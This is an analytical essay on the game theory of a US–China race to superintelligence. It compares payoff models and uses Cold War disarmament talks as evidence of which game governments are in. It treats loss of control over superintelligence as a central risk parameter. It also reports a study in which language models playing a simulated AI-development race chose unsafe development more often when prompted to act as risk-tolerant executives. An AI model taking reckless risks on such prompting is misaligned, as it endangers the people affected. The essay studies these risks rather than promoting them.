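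The third is damage to a country's own institutions. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China might therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

The two authors conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to restraint alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. This fits their claim that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

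The worked example also describes an assurance game, but it requires much more assurance than the payoff table. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The example treats those two outcomes as equally bad. Building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and waiting carries a 20 percent chance, so the United States builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint, compared with about 11 percent under the payoff table's numbers.

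Katzke and Futerman rule out deadlock by assuming "defensive realism", the theory that states seek security above all. In the example, the United States builds superintelligence only to avoid disaster, and gains nothing from winning except safety. They adopt this assumption because advocates of racing usually say they want to prevent a rival's dominance rather than achieve their own. A defender of the deadlock view can reply that governments also want power, wealth and prestige.

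Adding those motives changes the game, but often not into a deadlock. Suppose disaster is worth −100, the present situation is worth 0, and winning with the system under control has some positive value. If its rival holds back, a country that races has a 90 percent chance of that prize and a 10 percent chance of disaster, so it will race if the prize is worth more than about 11. If both race with even odds, each country loses half the time and loses control of its own system in a tenth of its victories. Disaster is then 55 percent likely, and a country prefers this race to mutual restraint only if the prize is worth more than about 122. Between those two values, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Ambition alone would put two evenly matched governments in a deadlock only if they wanted victory more than they feared destruction.

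Economic benefits are a more serious problem for the argument, because both countries could enjoy them even in a close race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush recklessly to superintelligence for economic reasons. Such a promise would remove the fear that drives the race in *The Manhattan Trap*, so if the race continued, fear could not have been its only cause.

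The argument about domestic institutions is also weaker for China. Katzke and Futerman apply it to American democracy, with its checks and balances. Leaders of a one-party state might not object to more concentrated power if they expected to hold it, although they could fear that a faction or a general would seize the AI system first. Even in a democracy, the officials who decide whether to race might be among those who would gain power.

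### What restraint would have to offer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at the assurance game, but by starting with the payoffs they attribute to the racing view and changing them one argument at a time.

| After which argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
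| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Between the two |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The first change comes from the variety of dangers. They list five: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical work on alignment could at best remove the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time to develop than a race allows. A race also makes safety testing less useful, because competition may prevent anyone from stopping the release of a system found to be dangerous.

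Mutual restraint ranks above a mutual race in every row, including the first, so the table cannot show that a government with the opposite ranking is mistaken. The arguments may still apply to such a government. For example, a government in a deadlock might assign 4 to racing alone, 3 to a mutual race, 2 to mutual restraint and 0 to restraint alone. The same three changes would turn these payoffs into 3, 2, 4 and 0, which is an assurance game. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers carries much meaning, so this arithmetic cannot prove that the arguments are strong enough to reverse the government's ranking. It shows only that they shift the payoffs toward mutual restraint. A government that placed a very high value on speed could accept all three arguments and still prefer a mutual race.

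The meaning of R also changes between the rows. At first it is the outcome in which nobody races. By the last row it includes the benefits of active cooperation, such as joint safety research, common testing standards and less risk of military escalation. The increase from 3 to 5 depends on obtaining those benefits. A government might value joint safety research but still reject restraint because it wants to develop AI as fast as possible.

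This problem is larger in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026), which argues from the economics of shared resources. Babic and Wong say that competitors in a true race want something that only one can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They say AI models have the opposite properties. OpenAI could shut Chinese users out of its models, but one person's use of a model barely reduces anyone else's, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases under open licences. Babic and Wong note that some economists describe this combination as a stag hunt.

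The argument works for software, since both governments can use the same model, but each also wants the stronger military and the lead in AI, which only one can have. Whether a good is excludable doesn't determine whether a government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The gains that Babic and Wong expect from cooperation also don't require either country to slow down. Beijing and Washington could set up a crisis hotline and sell each other chips while racing to build superintelligence.

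The value of mutual restraint can also depend on its terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing might then rank a more equal agreement above the race, and the race above an agreement that froze the American lead. The symmetrical models do not cover this case because neither side starts ahead.

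### What governments should prefer and what they do prefer

A defender of the deadlock view can reply that all these arguments describe the preferences governments ought to have, which may not be the ones they do have. The wording often supports this reply. Martin and Kelly write about the "rational" choice, and Babic and Wong conclude that both countries "should build bridges". Other arguments depend on conditions that governments may not meet. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race.

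The reply is least effective against the single-round model by Abraham and colleagues, whose main assumption is only that governments believe haste adds some danger. Even many people who favour racing believe that. The objection about missing benefits is a better one to that model. Within its limits, the reply succeeds against the other arguments for restraint. They offer reasons to fear a race, but a reason that persuades a philosopher or an analyst at RAND may not have persuaded anyone in the White House or the Chinese leadership.

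This does not show that either government has deadlock preferences. A model cannot establish how a government ranks R and P by assuming the ranking, whichever order it assumes. Evidence that officials have not accepted the case for restraint also does not show why. They may think the danger is small, value speed or victory more than safety, or want restraint but doubt that the other side would join.

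Argument could change a government's mind in some of these cases. If a government wants above all to survive and wrongly thinks that advanced AI is easy to control, Katzke and Futerman have told it something relevant to its own goals. If it understands the danger and accepts it for the sake of faster growth or a chance at supremacy, calling it irrational would only express disagreement with its values.

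*The Manhattan Trap* itself comes close to conceding the point. Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle to controlling superintelligence than the technical difficulty of inspections. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote about verifying nuclear arms control and argued that inspections can only help governments that already recognise an arms race as futile and dangerous. Two governments in an assurance game would already recognise this and would lack only confidence in each other. If political will is missing, at least one government may not see the race as Katzke and Futerman do.

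## How risk, reward and relative position decide which game it is

How a government ranks the four outcomes depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, what it expects to gain by winning, and how likely it thinks it is to win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns these judgements into a model simple enough to work through by hand. Depending on the values given to each, the game can be a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

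Restraint in this model means that neither country builds superintelligence and nothing changes, which is worth 0 to both. If anyone builds it, there is a probability *p* that the winner loses control, and the resulting catastrophe costs each side *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *L*. When both race, a side wins with probability *q*. It is convenient to write *g* for what a side expects from a mutual race if nothing goes wrong:

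*g* = *qW* − (1 − *q*)*L*

The four payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| Mutual restraint (R) | 0 |
| Mutual race (P) | (1 − *p*)*g* − *pD* |
| Restraint alone (S) | −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* |

A side is tempted to race while its rival holds back (T above R) if

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

It prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint (P above R) if *g* is positive and

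*p* < *g* / (*g* + *D*).

Since *g* is always smaller than *W*, the second threshold is lower than the first. As a government raises its estimate of the danger from zero, it can therefore move from a deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma and then to an assurance game, always in that order.

### Where the thresholds fall

Suppose that winning has a payoff of 10, losing −4 and a catastrophe −90. Temptation then ends at a 10 percent risk, whatever a side's chance of winning. The preference for a mutual race ends at a lower risk, which depends on that chance. For two evenly matched sides, *g* is 3, so each prefers the race only while the risk is below 3.2 percent. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, its *g* is 7.2 and its threshold is 7.4 percent. The other side's *g* is −1.2, so it never prefers the race, even if superintelligence is perfectly safe.

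At a 5 percent risk, the favourite gets 5 from racing alone, about 2.3 from a mutual race and 0 from mutual restraint, which is a deadlock ranking. The underdog's payoffs are the same except that it gets −5.6 from a mutual race, which gives it a prisoner's dilemma ranking. In this asymmetric deadlock, the underdog would sign a treaty that the favourite would refuse. If both came to believe the risk was 8 percent, both would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

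The post mostly discusses the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual deterrence cannot prevent an AI race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, the temptation to race lasts up to a 50 percent risk only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, as in the example above, the temptation ends at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the temptation ends at 1 percent. The post's title is still too strong, because anyone who puts the risk below the threshold is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

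The post mentions Deadlock only in its footnotes, which say that "nothing much interesting happens" when the assumptions that exclude it are relaxed. In the basic version, the two sides are evenly matched and losing is as bad as winning is good. That makes *g* zero, so both sides prefer restraint if there is any danger at all. Deadlock is possible for a side only if its chance of winning is above *L* / (*W* + *L*), which is 29 percent with the numbers above.

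The fear of losing therefore raises the trust that an assurance game requires, which is not how advocates of racing usually present it. A larger *L* doesn't affect temptation, because a side that races alone cannot lose, and it lowers *g*, which makes a preference for the mutual race less likely. At a 20 percent risk, with even odds and the same payoffs, a side should hold back if it sees more than about a 36 percent chance that its rival will too. If *L* is 20 instead of 4, the threshold is about 55 percent. The threshold also rises as the risk falls toward the 10 percent boundary, and at a 12 percent risk it is about 75 percent even when *L* is only 4.

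If the rival is certain to race, a side faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the size of the catastrophe, *D*, doesn't affect whether racing (P) is better for it than holding back (S). This is also the central result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where one country's waiting does nothing to reduce the shared danger, so a worse disaster doesn't make it more reluctant to deploy. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace and a more destructive war raises the threshold for a first strike. In the LessWrong model, *D* matters only because there is an outcome in which nobody builds.

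### If restraint has a price

The value of 0 for mutual restraint leaves out the medicines and economic growth that a halt would delay. If these are worth 5 to each side, mutual restraint is worth −5. More generally, if they are worth *c*, each side is tempted to race while *p* is below (*W* + *c*) / (*W* + *D*), and prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint while *p* is below (*g* + *c*) / (*g* + *D*).

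| Side | Prefers a mutual race below, if restraint is free | Prefers a mutual race below, if restraint costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Favourite (80 percent) | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Underdog (20 percent) | Never | 4.3% |

The temptation to defect now ends at a risk of 15 percent rather than 10. The bigger change is that the underdog can now prefer the race even though it expects to lose. With these odds, both sides prefer the race when the risk is below 4.3 percent, and the threshold would be lower with a weaker underdog. Below about 1.2 percent, each side would even rather let its rival build superintelligence alone than have nobody build it, so R falls below S, contrary to the usual assumption. Deadlock on both sides therefore arises most easily when a treaty means forgoing benefits, and ending it would take a treaty that gives up fewer of them.

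Deadlock is also less likely if a mutual race is riskier than a lone one. The model uses the same *p* for both, but a close race may leave less time for safety. If the risk is 5 percent when one country races and 12 percent when both do, then even the favourite is in a prisoner's dilemma when restraint is free. It prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and mutual restraint to a mutual race.

The post also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system can cause one too, pausing may be the best choice whatever the rival does, as the post's author notes in a reply to a reader. If each racer's system independently has a probability *p* of escaping control, then with the original payoffs and even odds, the two sides prefer a mutual race only when *p* is below 1.6 percent. Between about 7.5 and 10 percent, the game becomes Chicken. Each side would still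 like to be the only one racing, but if its rival races, the added danger of joining outweighs the expected gain. Above 10 percent, neither side wants to race at all.

### What a pause does to a lead

In the LessWrong model, the favourite has the most to lose from mutual restraint, because a halt cancels a victory it expects. Roussel and colleagues instead conclude that the country that is behind is harder to persuade to accept restraint. The conclusions differ because the two analyses treat the contest during a pause differently.

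In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *v*, where *v* is the winner's advantage. If *v* is 1, the winner takes everything. Losing control costs both countries *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. A country that races avoids a catastrophe with probability *s*, which they set at 0.85, but it gains speed over a rival that pauses. Let *h* be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the contest is. A country will pause if its rival pauses when

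*C* ≥ (*v* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × (1 − *h*) − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (*sv* / (1 − *s*)) × (e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × (1 − *h*) − 1.

Both thresholds are lower for a country with a better chance of winning, because it has less to gain from the extra speed. These are the results when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues plot:

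| | Evenly matched | 88 percent favourite | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses, once *C* reaches | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the other races, once *C* reaches | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

The four "worlds" differ in whether each country races or pauses. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races on. For evenly matched countries, the game is Preemption while *C* is below 1.6, Trust from there up to 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. When one country is an 88 percent favourite, Preemption ends at 1.4, because above that the favourite would rather pause alone than add to the danger. Subversion then lasts until *C* reaches 3.6, after which the laggard pauses too.

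No value of *C* produces a deadlock. If *m* is what a country expects from a mutual pause, a mutual race pays it

*sm* − (1 − *s*)*C*.

When *s* is 0.85, the payoff from a mutual race is 85 percent of the mutual-pause payoff, *m*, minus 15 percent of the cost of a catastrophe, *C*. This is always worse than *m*. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, *m* is 0.5, so if *C* is 1, the payoff from a mutual race is 0.275.

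The algebra is right, but it rests on an odd idea of a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe a complete halt to the development of superintelligence, yet their formula still gives each pausing country its usual chance of a safe win. In effect, both countries keep working carefully until one of them succeeds. Racing then offers the same prize with more danger, so neither would prefer it. The formula also fits poorly with their interpretation of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, because one country still wins however large σ is.

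If a pause meant that nobody won, deadlock would return. Suppose each country valued a pause at 0.25, between a safe loss and a safe win. With the other settings unchanged, two evenly matched countries would prefer a mutual race to a pause while *C* was below about 1.2. The 88 percent favourite would prefer the race up to about 3.3, and its rival would never prefer it. As in the LessWrong model, the leader is the one with deadlock preferences.

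So a lead has no fixed effect on a government's willingness to hold back. A leader loses little by waiting if it expects to resume the contest from the same position, but it has a reason to refuse a halt that would end the contest. A country that is behind may welcome a permanent halt. A pause that preserves its rival's lead may only postpone its defeat, though it might still accept one if the danger were great enough. Which game Washington and Beijing are in could therefore depend on whether an agreement has an end date and how their relative positions change while it is in force.

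*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how quickly those positions might change if one side cheated. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets most of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. Those methods run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Near-equals therefore have less time to notice a secret advance and respond, which makes restraint between them more fragile even if both want it. The paper cannot show that both would want restraint, because its model assumes that a mutual pause reduces danger and cost while leaving each country's share of strategic control unchanged.

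Deadlock is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), although mutual restraint still allows progress. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, means keeping level with safety research. Both firms earn more if they advance together, so speed has benefits that don't depend on beating a rival.

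They find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety research can keep up with development that runs at 40 percent of full speed. Pacing then lowers growth by 6 percentage points, to 4 percent a year. By their formulas, both firms would rather race forever than pace forever if racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster below 6 percent.

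That is a deadlock in which both players accept considerable danger, but it concerns companies, for which a disaster means only the loss of future profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that gave any weight to its citizens' lives beyond the income they produce would have a lower cutoff. Their model also supports the idea of a leader that waits. In its pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, and the leader eventually stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower adds no danger while it catches up, because only the most advanced system creates risk.

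### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how closely behaviour follows the game by putting people into a race with known payoffs. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an expected nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

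Each round on its own was a deadlock, and the risk came only at the end, when the winner, but not the losers, could lose everything. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the version, and one who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback. The mutual race was therefore better only while the maximum risk was below 13.2 percent. Playing Unsafe against a Safe rival was worth 121.6 before the setback, so temptation lasted until 51.5 percent. These are the payoffs for the three versions, if each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep to it:

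| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

A maximum risk of 30 percent would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but none of the versions used that value. Changing only the risk turned the race from a deadlock into an assurance game, as in the LessWrong model.

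Behaviour changed much less. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the deadlock version and 56 percent of the time in both of the others. It would be hard to tell from these choices alone which game was one where both players did better by racing and which was one where both did much better by holding back. The experiment was designed to compare the 60 and 90 percent versions, and it found no difference between them. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

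The best predictor of whether a participant would play Unsafe was the opponent's previous move. In a statistical model without interactions, an opponent's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that the participant would play Unsafe in the next round. Fernández Domingos and Han also report that participants took more risks when they were behind, the finding that gives the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a model that accounted for participants' first moves, the effect was just significant, and it applied after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. It was not significant when the model left out first moves, and a simpler model estimated a slight effect in the opposite direction. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned comparisons had failed.

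The table also understates how hard it was to sustain restraint, because players could change course during the race. Someone who played Unsafe once and Safe in every other round would beat a consistently Safe opponent by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, doing this carried a risk of less than 7 percent. Players can therefore prefer mutual restraint and still have a strong incentive to cheat a little. Once such strategies were available, always playing Safe was not an equilibrium in any version. With a 90 percent maximum, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the opponent.

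The experiment is also a weak guide to how states would behave because only the reckless winner suffered a setback, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could harm everyone. The participants were playing for a few pounds and had no officials, generals or voters to answer to. Their behaviour shows that known payoffs leave a lot about people's choices unexplained, but it doesn't predict what governments would do.

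Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player race. With the same payoffs, the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time. In other runs, instructions describing a company's executive as more willing to take risks raised the share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

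These choices are not reliable evidence of preferences about AI races. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. They did not run the full test on the larger models, which may have understood the game better. Either way, the results are a warning about simulations that use language models to stand in for the US and Chinese governments, because a change in the instructions can make a simulated government cautious or reckless without any change in its supposed interests.

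### Where the numbers come from

The experimenters knew which game their participants were playing because they had set the payoffs, but a modeller has to assume the payoffs of the American and Chinese governments.

Small changes in the modeller's assumptions can change which outcome the countries prefer. Suppose two evenly matched countries put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and value winning at 10, losing at −4 and restraint at 0. If they value a catastrophe at −50, they prefer a mutual race, and if they value it at −60, they prefer mutual restraint. Nobody could tell from speeches or strategy documents whether a government considers the loss of human control five times as bad as victory is good, or six times. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future. The reader added that real decision-makers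 don't reason that way, but might care a great deal about living longer themselves.

The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible on the company leaders' own estimates. But those estimates cover only *p*. An executive who puts the risk at 10 percent could still prefer the race if a halt meant giving up enough benefits. With the payoffs above, a loss of 90 from catastrophe and even odds, those benefits would have to be worth more than 6.3, or about two-thirds of the value of winning. Governments might also reject the executives' estimates.

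Roussel and colleagues face a similar problem. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. These signs are evidence about *C*, but the thresholds compare *C* with the value a government places on winning, which can rise at the same time. They also acknowledge that a country is not a single player. An American president, with an election every four years, may value a quick success differently from the country as a whole.

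A government's behaviour doesn't reveal which game it is in, because a government may race whether or not it would prefer mutual restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) describe a market in which firms race to AGI once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

A threshold can still show that some beliefs are hard to hold together. Suppose an official puts the risk at 20 percent, accepts the original payoffs and expects an even race, but still prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt. That official would have to value the benefits lost in a halt at more than 15.6, which is over one and a half times the value of winning the race.

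## What evidence can tell deadlock from a dilemma or a lack of trust

Racing is a stable outcome in all three games, so rising budgets, hurried releases and hostile speeches do not show which game the two governments are in.

Conciliatory speeches are also hard to interpret. Even a government that prefers the race would gain by persuading its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to praise disarmament in public. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns against treating even formal talks as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative, since states often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims.

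Better evidence comes from occasions when a government has to choose between outcomes that players would rank differently depending on the game. This happened several times during the Cold War, and historians can now read many of the American documents about those choices.

### Offers that force a choice

Suppose a rival offers a treaty of mutual restraint with equal terms and inspections that would catch any violation. Accepting leads to mutual restraint (R) and refusing leads to mutual competition (P), so only a government with deadlock preferences, which ranks P above R, would refuse.

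Real inspections are less reliable. Suppose the treaty would bind the government itself, but its rival would keep to it only with probability *v*. Accepting then has an expected payoff of

*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*,

while refusing still brings P. With the illustrative numbers from the first section, a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences accepts if *v* is above one-half, and one with assurance preferences accepts if it is above one-third. A government with deadlock preferences never accepts. At 30 percent all three refuse, so a refusal reveals nothing. At 90 percent only the deadlock government does. The exact thresholds depend on the numbers, but a refusal is always stronger evidence of deadlock when the inspections are better.

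A government's acceptance of a treaty is informative only if the treaty is hard to evade. Otherwise, a government in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma could sign, cheat and hope that its rival complied.

A government can argue for years about whether a rival's offer is balanced, but it has less room to argue if the rival accepts the government's own terms. If it wants mutual restraint, it should then try to close the deal. If it prefers the race and expected its proposal to be refused, it has to withdraw the proposal, add conditions or change the subject. The two cases can look alike for a while, because a quick acceptance may persuade even a sincere government that it could have asked for more.

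### The disarmament talks of 1955

In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what the Western powers had been proposing on disarmament. Four months later, the United States suspended its own proposals. The talks took place behind closed doors in a United Nations subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) gives a detailed account of them.

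For years Moscow had demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, regardless of inspection or of cuts in other forces. It dropped that demand in September 1954 and returned to it in February 1955. In March it resumed negotiating on the basis of an Anglo-French plan for disarmament in stages, and its offer of 10 May went further.

| Issue | Western position | Soviet position in March | Soviet position on 10 May |
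|---|---|---|---|
| Size of armed forces | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A one-third cut for all five | Western figures |
| Nuclear disarmament | Late in the cuts to conventional forces | Halfway through them | Western timing |
| Inspection body | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One |
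| Moving to the next stage | After inspectors report | On a fixed timetable | Unchanged |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Only to agreed sites | Unchanged |

Moscow also proposed banning nuclear tests and setting up control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. It conceded that a country could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors. But it wanted all foreign military bases closed within two years, and it left the punishment of violations to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

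Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the offer looked "too good to be true". James Wadsworth, the American delegate, was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas. On 18 May the Western majority adjourned the talks until after a July summit, although the Soviet delegation wanted to continue.

At the summit, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised offer without the base closures or the two-year timetable. He added a cap on the forces of smaller countries, which would have blocked NATO's plan for a West German army of 500,000. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended that spring. President Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could photograph the other from the air. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, placed a "reservation"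 on every position the United States had taken before the summit.

*Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that Washington did not want an agreement at the time, so the game was a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This is a deadlock in Oye's broad sense, which requires only one government to prefer the race. Evangelista traces the American position to domestic pressure for arming, which models leave out when they treat a government as a single player.

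The argument does not depend on whether Moscow was sincere. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have made the offer partly to improve the atmosphere before the summit. If the offer was a bluff, Washington could have exposed it by accepting.

Part of the private record strongly supports Evangelista. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet offer, Stassen recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower agreed that a ban had little chance of removing the danger. American officials were privately preparing to abandon the goal just after Moscow had accepted the Western schedule for reaching it.

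Other papers are harder to classify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) told the Secretary of Defense that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that did not seriously harm American security. They may have preferred an arms race to mutual disarmament. But they based the judgement on past Soviet conduct, so they may have expected Moscow to cheat, which would have left the United States with S instead of R.

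Some officials said what might change their minds. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* records an argument that Soviet intentions would be easier to judge in areas other than disarmament, such as a treaty on Austria, the unification of Germany or free trade. If Moscow cooperated there, the argument went, a disarmament agreement would follow "almost as a matter of course". The four occupying powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May 1955, five days after the Soviet disarmament offer, but no disarmament agreement followed. The other conditions remained unmet, so officials who doubted Moscow could still say it had not passed the test.

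Official US policy favoured an agreement. A report circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* cites a National Security Council decision of 30 June 1955 that the United States should "actively seek" a system for regulating and reducing armaments. A government can adopt such a policy without wanting any agreement it is likely to be offered, but the discussion on 26 May suggests that Eisenhower was interested in some limits. He wanted controls on bombers, submarines and missiles, with radar stations in any country. He also worried that if the Russians learned of Stassen's plan, they would treat it as a starting point and press for further concessions, a fear that makes sense only if he expected real bargaining.

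The difficulty of inspection could also explain the American refusal. Moscow itself said that inspectors could not reliably find hidden bombs. *v* was therefore low for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and even a government that sincerely wanted abolition might have refused. This explanation is weaker for limits on soldiers, who are harder to hide. Yet when Soviet negotiators pressed for the old Western figure of 1 to 1.5 million soldiers in 1956, the United States rejected it and proposed 2.5 million. Stassen replied that the West had offered the lower figure under conditions that Moscow still did not accept.

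All this is good evidence of a deadlock over the disarmament plan the two sides had been discussing, but much weaker evidence that Washington preferred an unlimited arms race to every possible agreement. Stassen's plan would have stabilised the means of delivering nuclear weapons and provided warning of surprise attack, while leaving the United States what he called its "great nuclear capability".

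### Proposals written to be refused

In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, Nogee (1960) argues that the American and Soviet governments had learned to negotiate without any risk of agreement, which he calls "gamesmanship". Each plan had popular features and at least one condition that the other side could not accept, which Nogee calls the "joker". When the other side rejected the plan, the government that proposed it could accuse its rival of opposing disarmament altogether.

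The American Baruch Plan of the 1940s would have put atomic energy under international control. It also required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators, a condition Moscow was known to oppose. The Soviet alternative was to ban the bomb without a workable inspection system. Moscow's proposal to cut troops by one-third sounded equal but would have preserved the advantage of its much larger army. Nogee identifies the closure of foreign bases as the "joker" in the Soviet offer of May 1955, meaning the term the other side could not accept, because it would in effect have dissolved NATO.

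Nogee explains how negotiators can appear to converge for years without getting nearer to a treaty. A government can concede a point that no longer serves its purpose and introduce a new obstacle elsewhere. In 1957, Moscow accepted the American figure of 2.5 million troops for the first stage of disarmament but asked for a limit of 1.5 million in the second, which in Nogee's view only postponed the breakup of NATO. The United States offered lower limits in later stages if the two sides made progress on their political disputes. Counting the points of agreement in the published proposals would have made the two sides look closer than they were.

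An unacceptable condition, or joker, does not prove that a government prefers the race. Nogee allows that some jokers may have been bargaining points and others may have reflected unresolved disputes within a government. The other side's response once a joker is removed is better evidence. Bulganin dropped the demand for base closures in July 1955, and Washington still withdrew its earlier positions, although his proposal for a new limit on the West German army gave it another reason to object.

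In the talks on a nuclear test ban, by contrast, Moscow agreed in June 1957 for the first time to international control posts on its own territory, which removed the main Western objection to a ban. The United States accepted the idea in principle but demanded that both sides also stop producing nuclear material for weapons. Nogee considered this condition a joker, a term included to make the other side refuse. The United States dropped it early in 1959. A government determined to prevent any agreement would have had little reason to drop it unless it had another obstacle ready.

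The wish to look good can also spoil talks that might have succeeded. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation, McDonnell (2023) concludes that governments have often been tempted to sabotage negotiations and publicly blame the other side. A government might do this because it wants no agreement, or because it expects the talks to fail and wants its rival to be blamed.

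### When a rival slows first

A government that slows down after its rival does is probably not in a deadlock, while one that keeps racing could be in either a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. The test is more useful when the two governments deal with each other repeatedly, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma may then also slow down if it expects its rival to resume racing otherwise.

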